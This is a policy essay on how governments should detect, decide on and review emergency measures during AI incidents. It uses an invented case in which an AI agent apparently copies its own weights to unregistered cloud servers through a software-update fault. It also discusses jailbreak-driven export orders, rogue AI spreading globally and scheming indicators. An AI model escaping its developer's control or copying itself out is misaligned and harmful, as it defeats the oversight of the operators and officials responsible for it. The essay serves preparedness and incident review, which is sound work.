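At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, an engineer at a cloud company phones a ministry's duty officer. A firm that doesn't seem to exist has rented 40 of the company's servers, and they contain a huge file that looks like the weights of a developer's newest frontier model. An AI agent is running on them, and it has written in its log that it copied itself there. There are three explanations:

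- Escape: the agent copied the weights out of the developer's network and is running without anyone's permission.
- Theft: a person copied the weights and set the agent running.
- Harmless: the developer authorised the copy, or the file belongs to some other model.

The ministry can choose from three measures. The second and third help only after an escape, when other agents might get out by the same route.

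| Measure | Cost per day | Harm averted per day | Worth ordering above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the 40 servers off from every network | $2 million | $480 million, after an escape or a theft | 0.4% for escape and theft together |
| Block the developer's agents from sending out large files | $10 million | $50 million, after an escape | 20% for escape |
| Suspend all the developer's long-running agents instead | $40 million | $100 million, after an escape | 60% for escape |

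### The first ninety minutes

The duty officer asks both companies to preserve their logs, then calls the deputy minister who will decide. To check the source, an analyst asks the engineer three questions: who saw the file, what prompted the search, and whether the cloud company competes with the developer. The engineer found the file personally while looking into a suspicious payment.

Three advisers privately write down their estimates, which average 10 percent each for escape and theft and 80 percent for a harmless explanation. The cloud company then runs the one fast test, calculating the file's hash, a short code that is practically unique to each file. The developer's security officer compares it with the hash of the real weights. The hashes would match in 60 percent of escapes and thefts and 10 percent of harmless cases. In the other escapes and thefts, the file would be compressed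 and so have a different hash. The hashes match, so the estimates rise to 30 percent each for escape and theft and fall to 40 percent for a harmless explanation.

An official who had no part in the assessment now challenges it, arguing that the developer may be running its own test, which could produce everything the ministry has seen. The deputy minister writes beneath the challenge: "We do not know. The security officer has no record of a test but has not reached the safety team."

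At 10:30 the deputy minister signs a provisional 24-hour order that isolates the 40 servers and blocks large outgoing files. The order does not suspend the agents, because that would require a 60 percent likelihood of escape and the estimate is 30 percent. The one-page record contains the three likelihoods, a low confidence rating, the test result, the challenge and the answer. Nobody has yet reproduced an escape, tested what the copy can do, or searched other companies' servers.

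Isolating the servers makes sense whether an agent or a thief put the weights there. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which players looked for similar measures. They had to advise the US president after a cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's help if it was a rogue AI agent. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

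### After one day

By Wednesday morning, the ministry's testers have rebuilt the agent's working environment on machines with no internet connection and run the agent 50 times. They have also run an older model and a public one there to learn whether only the new model can get out and what it can do that the others can't. The developer has received the evidence and answered questions about who may hold a copy of the weights, what left its network, and which other agents have the same access.

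**In the false-alarm case**, none of the 50 runs produces an escape. This is weak evidence, because a 1 percent escape rate would give the same result about 60 percent of the time. The developer's reply is much more useful. Its safety team had hired a contractor to test whether the agent would copy itself, and the contractor had invented a customer name so that the agent wouldn't recognise the test. The contractor proves this by logging in to the rental account while a ministry official watches.

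Such proof would be available in 95 percent of harmless cases and 1 percent of the others, so the probabilities of escape and theft fall to about 0.8 percent each. The deputy minister lifts the block on large files. But the combined probability of 1.6 percent is still above the 0.4 percent threshold for isolation, so the servers stay offline. Six hours later, an engineer finishes reading the servers' network records and finds that they contacted only the contractor's machines. The probability of escape or theft falls below 0.1 percent, and the servers go back online.

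**If the threat was real**, the agent copies itself out in 4 of the 50 runs, through a fault in the developer's system for installing software updates, and the older model never does. The developer had authorised nobody to send the file, and its logs show that the agent's own account sent it. The ministry would expect this evidence after 60 percent of escapes, 3 percent of thefts and 2 percent of harmless cases, which raises the probability of escape to 91 percent. The deputy minister keeps the servers isolated and suspends the developer's long-running agents for four days while the developer repairs the fault.

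### After two weeks

The ministry now needs a full assessment, with its sources, alternatives, assumptions and dissents. An outside team should also have checked whether the developer's logs are complete.

The assessment of the false alarm is short. The engineer had described the servers accurately, but the agent had copied itself within an authorised test, and no order remains in force.

In the real case, escape is now about 99 percent likely, and the important question is whether other copies exist. Investigators have found one at a cloud company abroad. It had never run, and a search for the original hash missed it because the agent had compressed it. Analysts think there is a 15 percent chance of a further copy, but they have low confidence in that estimate because several foreign companies have not searched their servers.

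The suspension ended after the developer repaired the fault and testers ran the agent 200 more times without an escape. Those runs practically rule out the old escape rate of 8 percent, but if the agent still escaped in 1 percent of runs, a test of this size would miss it about 13 percent of the time. A new provisional order therefore requires cloud companies to keep searching for 30 days. Gruetzemacher (2026) explains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a contained system may have left dormant copies elsewhere, and that relaxing containment before removing them would bring back the original threat.

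| Deadline | Escape | Theft | Harmless | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety minutes, both cases | 30% | 30% | 40% | Isolate the servers and block large files |
| One day, false alarm | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.4% | Isolate the servers for six more hours |
| One day, real threat | 91% | 5% | 4% | Isolate the servers and suspend long-running agents |
| Two weeks, false alarm | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | None |
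| Two weeks, real threat | 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Search for further copies |

### What each mistake would have cost

The next table shows the harm done in the first 24 hours plus the cost of the measures, in millions of dollars. The last column gives the average of the three outcomes, weighted by their likelihoods at 10:30 on Tuesday.

| Choice at ninety minutes | If harmless | If stolen | If escaped | Average |
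|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for the rest of the day | 0 | 480 | 580 | 318 |
| Isolate the servers and block large files | 11 | 41 | 94 | 45 |
| Isolate the servers and suspend long-running agents | 39 | 69 | 76 | 59 |

The narrow order is the best choice on average, but reviewers who knew the outcome could criticise it in either version of the case. In the false alarm it wasted $11 million, and after a real escape it cost $18 million more than a suspension would have. Doing nothing is the far more expensive mistake. The ranking could change if the suspension had no end date, because an 18-day suspension would cost $720 million.

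### When to trust a quick judgement

An experienced official might prefer to skip the estimates and rely on instinct. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when that is wise. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition and Klein studying experts' successes, but they largely agreed.

Klein found that fire commanders rarely compare options. A commander usually thinks of one plan, imagines carrying it out, and changes or replaces it if they foresee a problem. This works because commanders have seen many fires and can recognise, for example, the signs that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such intuition requires a regular environment with reliable cues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

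An official judging whether an AI agent has escaped has neither, because there have been very few cases and new models may behave differently from old ones. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that listed intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and court judges among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly.

But people can be expert at one task and not at a closely related one. A network engineer who has investigated hundreds of intrusions may recognise an unusual transfer at a glance, yet have no special insight into why an agent made it. The deputy minister could ask each adviser how many similar cases they have seen and how soon they found out whether they were right. The answers would be a better guide than the adviser's confidence. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become too confident when their evidence is flimsy but repetitive, as it would be if five officials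 forwarded the same engineer's report.

The evidence for experts' intuition is also limited, because researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation and past successes, without scoring their decisions. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas beat human judgement in 63 and did worse in only 8. But building a good formula requires many similar cases, which AI emergencies can't yet provide.

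### How often analysts use structured techniques

Intelligence analysts often skip structured techniques even when they have more than ninety minutes. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) reports that almost everyone RAND interviewed said many analysts found the techniques too slow, especially for urgent work. Supporters replied that using a technique early can save time later, when colleagues edit and agree on the text.

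The researchers then looked for the techniques in finished papers and found them in 6 of 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council papers, and 8 of 20 other CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers. They had mostly chosen longer papers, where they expected the techniques to be more common, so the share in urgent notes was probably lower. Analysts may also have used some techniques without mentioning them.

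Papers that used the structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. This modestly supports listing three explanations. However, Artner and colleagues did not check whether the papers were accurate, and none of the papers that used the techniques dealt mainly with a factual question about the present, such as whether an agent has escaped. The study therefore gives officials little reason to spend the first ninety minutes on a full technique.

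### What has to exist before the alarm

The invented ministry could act by 10:30 because the deputy minister answered the phone, the developer had somebody on duty who could compare hashes, and the cloud company cooperated. Besides the secure test site and model access that any urgent retest requires, a real ministry would need to arrange these in advance:

- a named decider and two deputies, with authority passing to the next person after ten minutes without an answer;
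- contacts at cloud companies as well as developers, who can act at night;
- cleared experts on call, including one who can challenge the assessment;
- written triggers for particular measures.

Officials without agreed triggers can lose much of their time deciding whether they have an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with the UK's AI Security Institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. The problem extends beyond these three countries. *Strengthening Emergency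 Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

A trigger should describe something a duty officer can establish quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are useful for monitoring a model over months, but nobody can reliably establish in ninety minutes that an agent is scheming. In the invented case, a better trigger would be that a cloud company finds a file matching a frontier model's weights on a server the developer has not registered.

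That trigger requires a confidential register of authorised copies. The register would have ended the false alarm within minutes if the safety team had listed its contractor's servers. Thieves could also use the register to find the copies, so the ministry would have to guard it closely.

Rehearsals can show whether the arrangements work, but they are weaker evidence about which measures would stop a real agent. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and most of the others were researchers. Players also doubted that the government could shut down selected infrastructure on short notice, and it is worth testing whether it can before an emergency.

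The threat was real in both the American and the European exercises. Officials who rehearse only real threats get no practice at standing down, and may learn that the dramatic explanation is always right. A ministry should make some rehearsals false alarms and tell players immediately afterwards whether the threat was real, because people need quick feedback to develop good intuition.

Governments have done little planning for AI emergencies so far. China's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but the listing doesn't show that anyone has rehearsed a response. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, notes that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, despite the state laws on reporting incidents. Curi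 (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that companies are making their own plans for the aftermath of a disaster, including a public revolt. Ministries should check that the companies' plans name someone who can compare a hash at any hour.

### Threats that move at machine speed

A checklist may be far too slow for an agent that copies itself. If the number of copies doubled every ten minutes, one copy would become 512 in ninety minutes. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents may move too fast for people to decide on a response, and proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. These breakers would be ready in advance and easy to reset.

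In the invented case, a circuit breaker could isolate the servers five minutes after the engineer's call and hold them offline for ninety minutes while the ministry runs its checks. Each hold would cost about $125,000. If the escape or theft were real, isolating the servers 85 minutes sooner would avert about $28 million of harm. The circuit breaker would therefore be worthwhile if more than about one trigger in 230 was real.

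Automatically suspending all the developer's long-running agents is much harder to justify by the same calculation. Each suspension would cost $2.5 million and avert about $6 million in losses if the escape were real, so more than two triggers in five would have to be real for the policy to pay for itself. A ministry should therefore authorise the cheap, local measure in advance and have a person decide whether to suspend the agents.

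Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents. If an AI system is working against its operators, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate, authorised escalation, because the system can adapt. Five minutes after the call, nobody would know which kind of incident it was. But Gruetzemacher's mildest measures for hostile systems include targeted isolation, so a short hold on 40 servers would be reasonable in either case.

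A fault like the one that put false missiles on American warning screens in 1980 could trigger an automatic hold, and so could a criminal who planted a matching file on a competitor's server. Each hold should therefore end after ninety minutes unless the decider renews it, and the system should not be able to extend a hold or apply it to more servers on its own.

None of this would help much if the agent had already spread around the world. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. RAND's Vermeer examined technical tools for countering a rogue AI that has spread globally, and concluded that the tools were unlikely to be reliable and that acting alone on short notice would be risky. Governments could save some time by agreeing on procedures now. Chatham House suggests protocols that international organisations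 could activate without waiting for states to reach consensus. In the invented case, such a protocol might have led the foreign cloud company to search for compressed copies on the first day.

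## Reviewing the decision afterwards

Review of an emergency order should start while it is still in force. In the cloud-server example, the deputy minister's first order expired after 24 hours, so somebody had to re-examine the evidence on Wednesday morning. No public account of the June 2026 order mentions such a deadline. Six days after that order, four House members were still asking, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, what criteria Commerce would use to rescind it, how long that would take and who would decide.

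### Provisional orders and how to renew them

A provisional order lapses on a set date unless officials renew it on fresh evidence. The requirement for fresh evidence matters more than the date, because renewal is easy without it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but the president doesn't have to present new evidence. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979.

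People who did not make the first judgement should reassess it. In 1973 Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, stuck to his estimate that war was unlikely through days of contrary evidence, and anyone who has put their name to an estimate will be tempted to do the same. The new team should write down its own estimate of the likelihood before it sees the old one.

Officials should also state in the order what would end or tighten it. The hypothetical 24-hour pause for Fable 5 would have ended if two weaker models reproduced Amazon's results. The order could also have extended the pause to vetted users if the technique produced an attack that no public model could write.

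Commerce's stated grounds for partly lifting the controls on 26 June were much harder to check. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which credits Anthropic's engagement with "significant progress" and mentions an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick had also determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. None of these grounds gave Anthropic a known target to aim for, and outsiders cannot verify them.

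Sometimes the evidence comes in slowly while the threat continues, as when cloud companies need a month to search for stolen copies of a model. A progress report on the search can then count as fresh evidence for renewing the order, but the renewed order should cover only what the search still needs.

### What to write down at the time

The table uses the cloud-server case as it stood when the deputy minister signed.

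| Entry | Example at 10:30 a.m. | What reviewers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence held, with arrival times | Matching hash; no network records yet | Whether officials ignored a fact or never had it |
| Likelihood | Escape 30 percent, theft 30 percent | How accurate the advisers are over many alarms |
| Confidence | Low | Whether officials tried to get better evidence |
| Dissent | The developer may be running its own test | Whether a correct warning went unanswered |
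| Measures rejected | Suspending all long-running agents, because escape was below 60 percent | Whether a better measure was available |
| Expected result | Servers isolated at once; cost of about $12 million a day | Whether the order worked as planned |

Officials can protect the record from later editing by publishing its hash the same day. Anyone who eventually reads the record can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is unchanged. Until then, the hash reveals nothing useful about the contents.

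### Hindsight and outcome bias

Reviewers without such a record have to rely on memory and on what they know now, and both mislead them. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four results had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. The effect persisted in a further experiment that asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

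People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked participants to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When participants believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A note written on 12 June is therefore better evidence of what an official thought at the time than the official's later recollection, even if that recollection is honest.

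Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess cases from their own field in which patients had been injured. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey found that outcomes affected participants' ratings, even though the participants who were asked said outcomes should not.

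*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) studied a decision closer to an emergency order. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that the city had gone without the precaution and that a flood had happened, then judged whether the city had been negligent. About three-quarters of those deciding beforehand thought the flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of those judging afterwards called the city negligent for going without it. Instructions designed to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

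Telling reviewers to be fair is therefore not enough. It would be better to give some of them only the record as it stood when the official signed, ask how likely they think the threat was and which measure they would have chosen, and then tell them what happened. This would be hard for the June order, because everyone who follows AI knows how it ended, but it would work for smaller alarms that get no press coverage.

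Reviewers should also separate the evidence officials had from the evidence they could have obtained. Reviewers can't fairly blame officials for ignoring Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, which came out after the order, but they can ask whether officials tried to run a similar comparison themselves.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The example below uses two invented advisers who each judged five alarms.

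| Alarm | Was the threat real? | Adviser A | Squared gap | Adviser B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| Brier score | | | 0.13 | | 0.18 |

Both advisers were on the right side of 50 percent four times out of five. Adviser B scores worse because B was almost certain that a real threat was false. But if the fifth alarm had also been false, B would have scored 0.0025 and A 0.09. Since a single outcome reverses the ranking, five forecasts are far too few to rank the advisers. Forecasts of routine model tests would give each adviser a longer record.

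The score also rewards honesty. An adviser who believes a threat is 10 percent likely can expect to score 0.09 by saying so, and a worse 0.13 by saying 30 percent to be safe.

A good decision based on a good forecast can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose an official leaves a model running on 50 separate occasions, each time because the danger is only 1 percent likely and a pause isn't worthwhile below 2 percent. The chance that at least one of those dangers is real is about 40 percent (1 minus 0.99 to the 50th power), even though the official did nothing wrong.

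Still, a disaster is some evidence of carelessness. If one official in ten is careless, and a careless official's decisions end in disaster five times as often as a careful official's, one disaster raises the probability that the official who made the decision is careless from 10 to about 36 percent. That justifies a review, but it would be a weak reason to dismiss anyone.

### The after-action review and its evidence

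The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help units learn from training exercises. For an emergency order, the steps would be:

1. Establish what officials expected, using the record they wrote at the time.
2. Build a single timeline of what happened from logs, messages and interviews.
3. Explain each important difference between the two, and look for luck where things went well.
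4. Decide what to keep and what to change, with a named person and a date for each change.
5. Try the changes in a rehearsal.

The evidence for such reviews is stronger than for most methods analysts use. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants. People and teams that held a review outperformed those that did not by 0.67 standard deviations, so the average performer with a review would beat about 75 percent of those without one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 79 percent. The two analyses cover much of the same literature, so they are not fully independent.

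An official should expect much less than this from reviewing a national decision. In a typical study, people practised a task, discussed it and soon did something similar again, and somebody could tell them how well they had done. A government might go two years between serious AI emergencies, face the next one with different officials and a newer model, and never find out for certain whether a threat was real. Rehearsals are much more like the studies, because officials can repeat them and the organisers know the right answer.

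Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also focused on reviews meant to help people learn rather than to appraise or punish them, so their results provide little evidence about a televised hearing.

### When a successful order removes the evidence

An order that stops an attack can look like a response to a false alarm, because no attack follows in either case. Suppose reviewers start out thinking the threat was as likely to be real as false, and a real threat had only a 5 percent chance of leading to a visible attack once the order took effect. Seeing no attack should then lower their estimate that the threat was real from 50 to about 49 percent, so it gives them almost no evidence about whether the threat was real.

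Reviewers can still test the claim behind an emergency order months later if the developer has kept the model and its old safeguards exactly as they were. Testers can then run the reported technique on harder tasks in a sealed environment. The order should therefore require the developer to preserve the model and those safeguards.

Logs from before the order can show whether anyone else was using the technique. In Fable's case, they would cover the three days when the model was public. If Anthropic also records the attempts its new classifier blocks, reviewers can see how many people tried the technique and what they wanted to do with it.

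Bringing a model back in stages could also produce evidence, but only if the first users resemble the people officials were worried about. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned first to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Safe use by these organisations would provide almost no evidence about what criminals might have done with the model.

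Models that the government did not act against are a better comparison. If GPT-5.5 provided the same help throughout June, as Anthropic says, reviewers can look for attacks that used that help. Reviewers will still be unable to decide a few cases, and they should be free to say so.

### Who should do the reviewing

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Starts within days and knows the systems | Staff have to judge their own superiors |
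| Inspector general | Can demand the department's records | The president can dismiss inspectors general, and removed more than a dozen in January 2025 |
| Legislature | Can issue subpoenas and question officials in public | Party loyalty, and few technical staff |
| Independent commission | Time, status and outside members | Whoever appoints it chooses the questions |
| Permanent accident board | Experienced investigators who do not assign blame | Often takes a year or more, and has to exist beforehand |

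The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of reviewers. The Robb–Silberman Commission, for example, had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence on Iraq.

Air-accident investigation is the most attractive model because it has a long record of finding causes in technical evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute engineers but excludes their lawyers. It investigates near misses as well as crashes, which is useful when disasters are rare. But its investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, while investigators of an AI incident may find that the developer has already replaced the AI model and deleted the logs.

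The nearest American equivalent for computer security was the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which President Biden ordered to be set up in 2021. Its members came from government and industry. In 2024 it issued an unusually blunt finding that Microsoft, a major government supplier, could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its customers' email.

The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025. Its stated reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to a memo quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board was then in the early stages of reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Moussouris, the security expert who later read Amazon's report on Fable, had been a member until the previous spring. She expected any new members to have to start again, because interview notes lose context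 that people in the room would have, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Full recordings of the interviews would preserve more of that context.

That February, the department's future deputy secretary told senators that it would reconstitute the board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In May, senators complained in a letter released by Sen. Warner's office (2025) that the department had already had more than four months to do so.

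Two bills from autumn 2026 would create something similar. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a five-member board with subpoena power. The Senate would confirm the members for five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. A president would find it harder to abolish a board set up by law than one set up by executive order. In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

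Markey's board would examine hacks by AI agents, including narrowly averted ones. That would address the problem METR faced at OpenAI, where the company controlled the terms of the investigation. It is less clear whether the board could review a government order about a jailbreak. It could look at gaps in federal oversight, but it would coordinate with the Commerce Secretary, whose department issued the June order. Congress could fix this by explicitly authorizing the board to review emergency interventions without the issuing department's involvement.

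### What scrutiny the June order has received

Nobody is publicly known to have completed a full review of the June order. Four days after it, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, said he had not been briefed on the reasoning and would withhold judgement. Senator Angus King, an independent, also wanted to see the basis for the order and was sceptical because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*.

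In their letter of 18 June, the House members offered to hold a classified meeting. On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent nine further questions to six senior officials and asked for an answer within 30 days (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). The questions include how the government will distinguish isolated jailbreaks from unacceptable capabilities, how companies can rebut an accusation, and how officials record the model changes they demand informally. No reply to either letter is publicly known. Kessler's July testimony established mainly that no formal interagency review had taken place.

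A court might have forced the government to produce its evidence. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal judge to vacate the order. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Its lawyer said the case was about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question. A government can often avoid a ruling by lifting an order before a hearing, so a review should not depend on a lawsuit.

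Courts can examine the basis of a security decision when a case lasts long enough. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling. The case concerned a different decision by a different department, so the ruling does not show that the June order was baseless.

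Congress has further opportunities to review the order. In early December, Lutnick agreed to testify about Nvidia and export controls, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026). Members could ask him about Fable at the same hearing. House Democrats, who take control in January 2027, have promised investigations, but Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, describes these investigations as aimed at AI companies whose agents hacked other systems. House Democrats could also ask Commerce's inspector general to review the order, much as House Oversight Democrats (2026) did in February over a sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates.

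An after-action review would start with these questions:

| Step | Questions still to answer about June |
|---|---|
| What officials expected | What did the government's tests of Fable 5 predict before release? On 12 June, what harm did officials expect, how likely did they think it was, and how long did they expect the models to be offline? |
| What happened | What exactly did the NSA test? Did anyone besides Amazon use the technique? What did defenders lose in 18 days? |
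| Why the two differed | Did the other companies that called officials have their own evidence? Did anyone in government try weaker models before the letter went out? |
| What to change | Which finding justified lifting the controls, and what would justify reimposing them? Would blocking the technique or limiting access have been enough? |

Some of these questions arise because the public accounts conflict. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. If so, reviewers should find out what changed between that approval and the order three days after release. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on a risk evaluation, but a senior official had earlier blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls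 on latest AI models*). Both could have contributed, and a dated record of the decision would show how much weight each received.

Reviewers should examine any harm the suspension may have caused as closely as they examine the threat. The senators wrote that a Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, and took this as a sign that the order had helped foreign competitors. Share prices move for many reasons, so reviewers should look instead at how many customers switched to Chinese models and stayed with them. They should also examine OpenAI's decision on 26 June to limit access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, because a review of formal orders alone would miss any restrictions that officials obtained through informal requests.

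### Secrecy and legal liability

Officials may refuse a review because the evidence includes intelligence sources or a working jailbreak. The senators suggested a public answer with a classified annex, and a review could do the same. Reviewers with security clearances would read everything, then publish the likelihoods, the dissent, the rejected measures and their own conclusions. A jailbreak becomes less sensitive once developers have blocked it, so the order could set a date for releasing the technical details unless somebody shows they would still help an attacker.

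The Export Control Reform Act already provides for the relevant congressional committees to receive some secret records on export controls when the chairman or the senior minority member requests them. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced that Senator Elizabeth Warren had invoked a statutory power in July 2026 to demand records on AI chip exports to China. The same approach could work for the June order, though a department determined to resist can still delay.

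Legal liability discourages both companies and government departments from being frank. A company's lawyers will tell engineers not to write that they ignored a warning, and a department's lawyers may prefer that nobody record a dissent. In aviation, American law deals with this by keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, though courts can still use the facts its investigators collect. Similarly, the board proposed in Markey's bill would not assign legal fault.

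A review that assigns no blame should run alongside enforcement without replacing it, because otherwise it could let people escape responsibility. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the December hearing that the recent AI hacks trace back to human decisions, and that the law can hold operators responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. The review's protection should cover honest mistakes and candid opinions, but people who destroy logs or lie to the reviewers should lose it.
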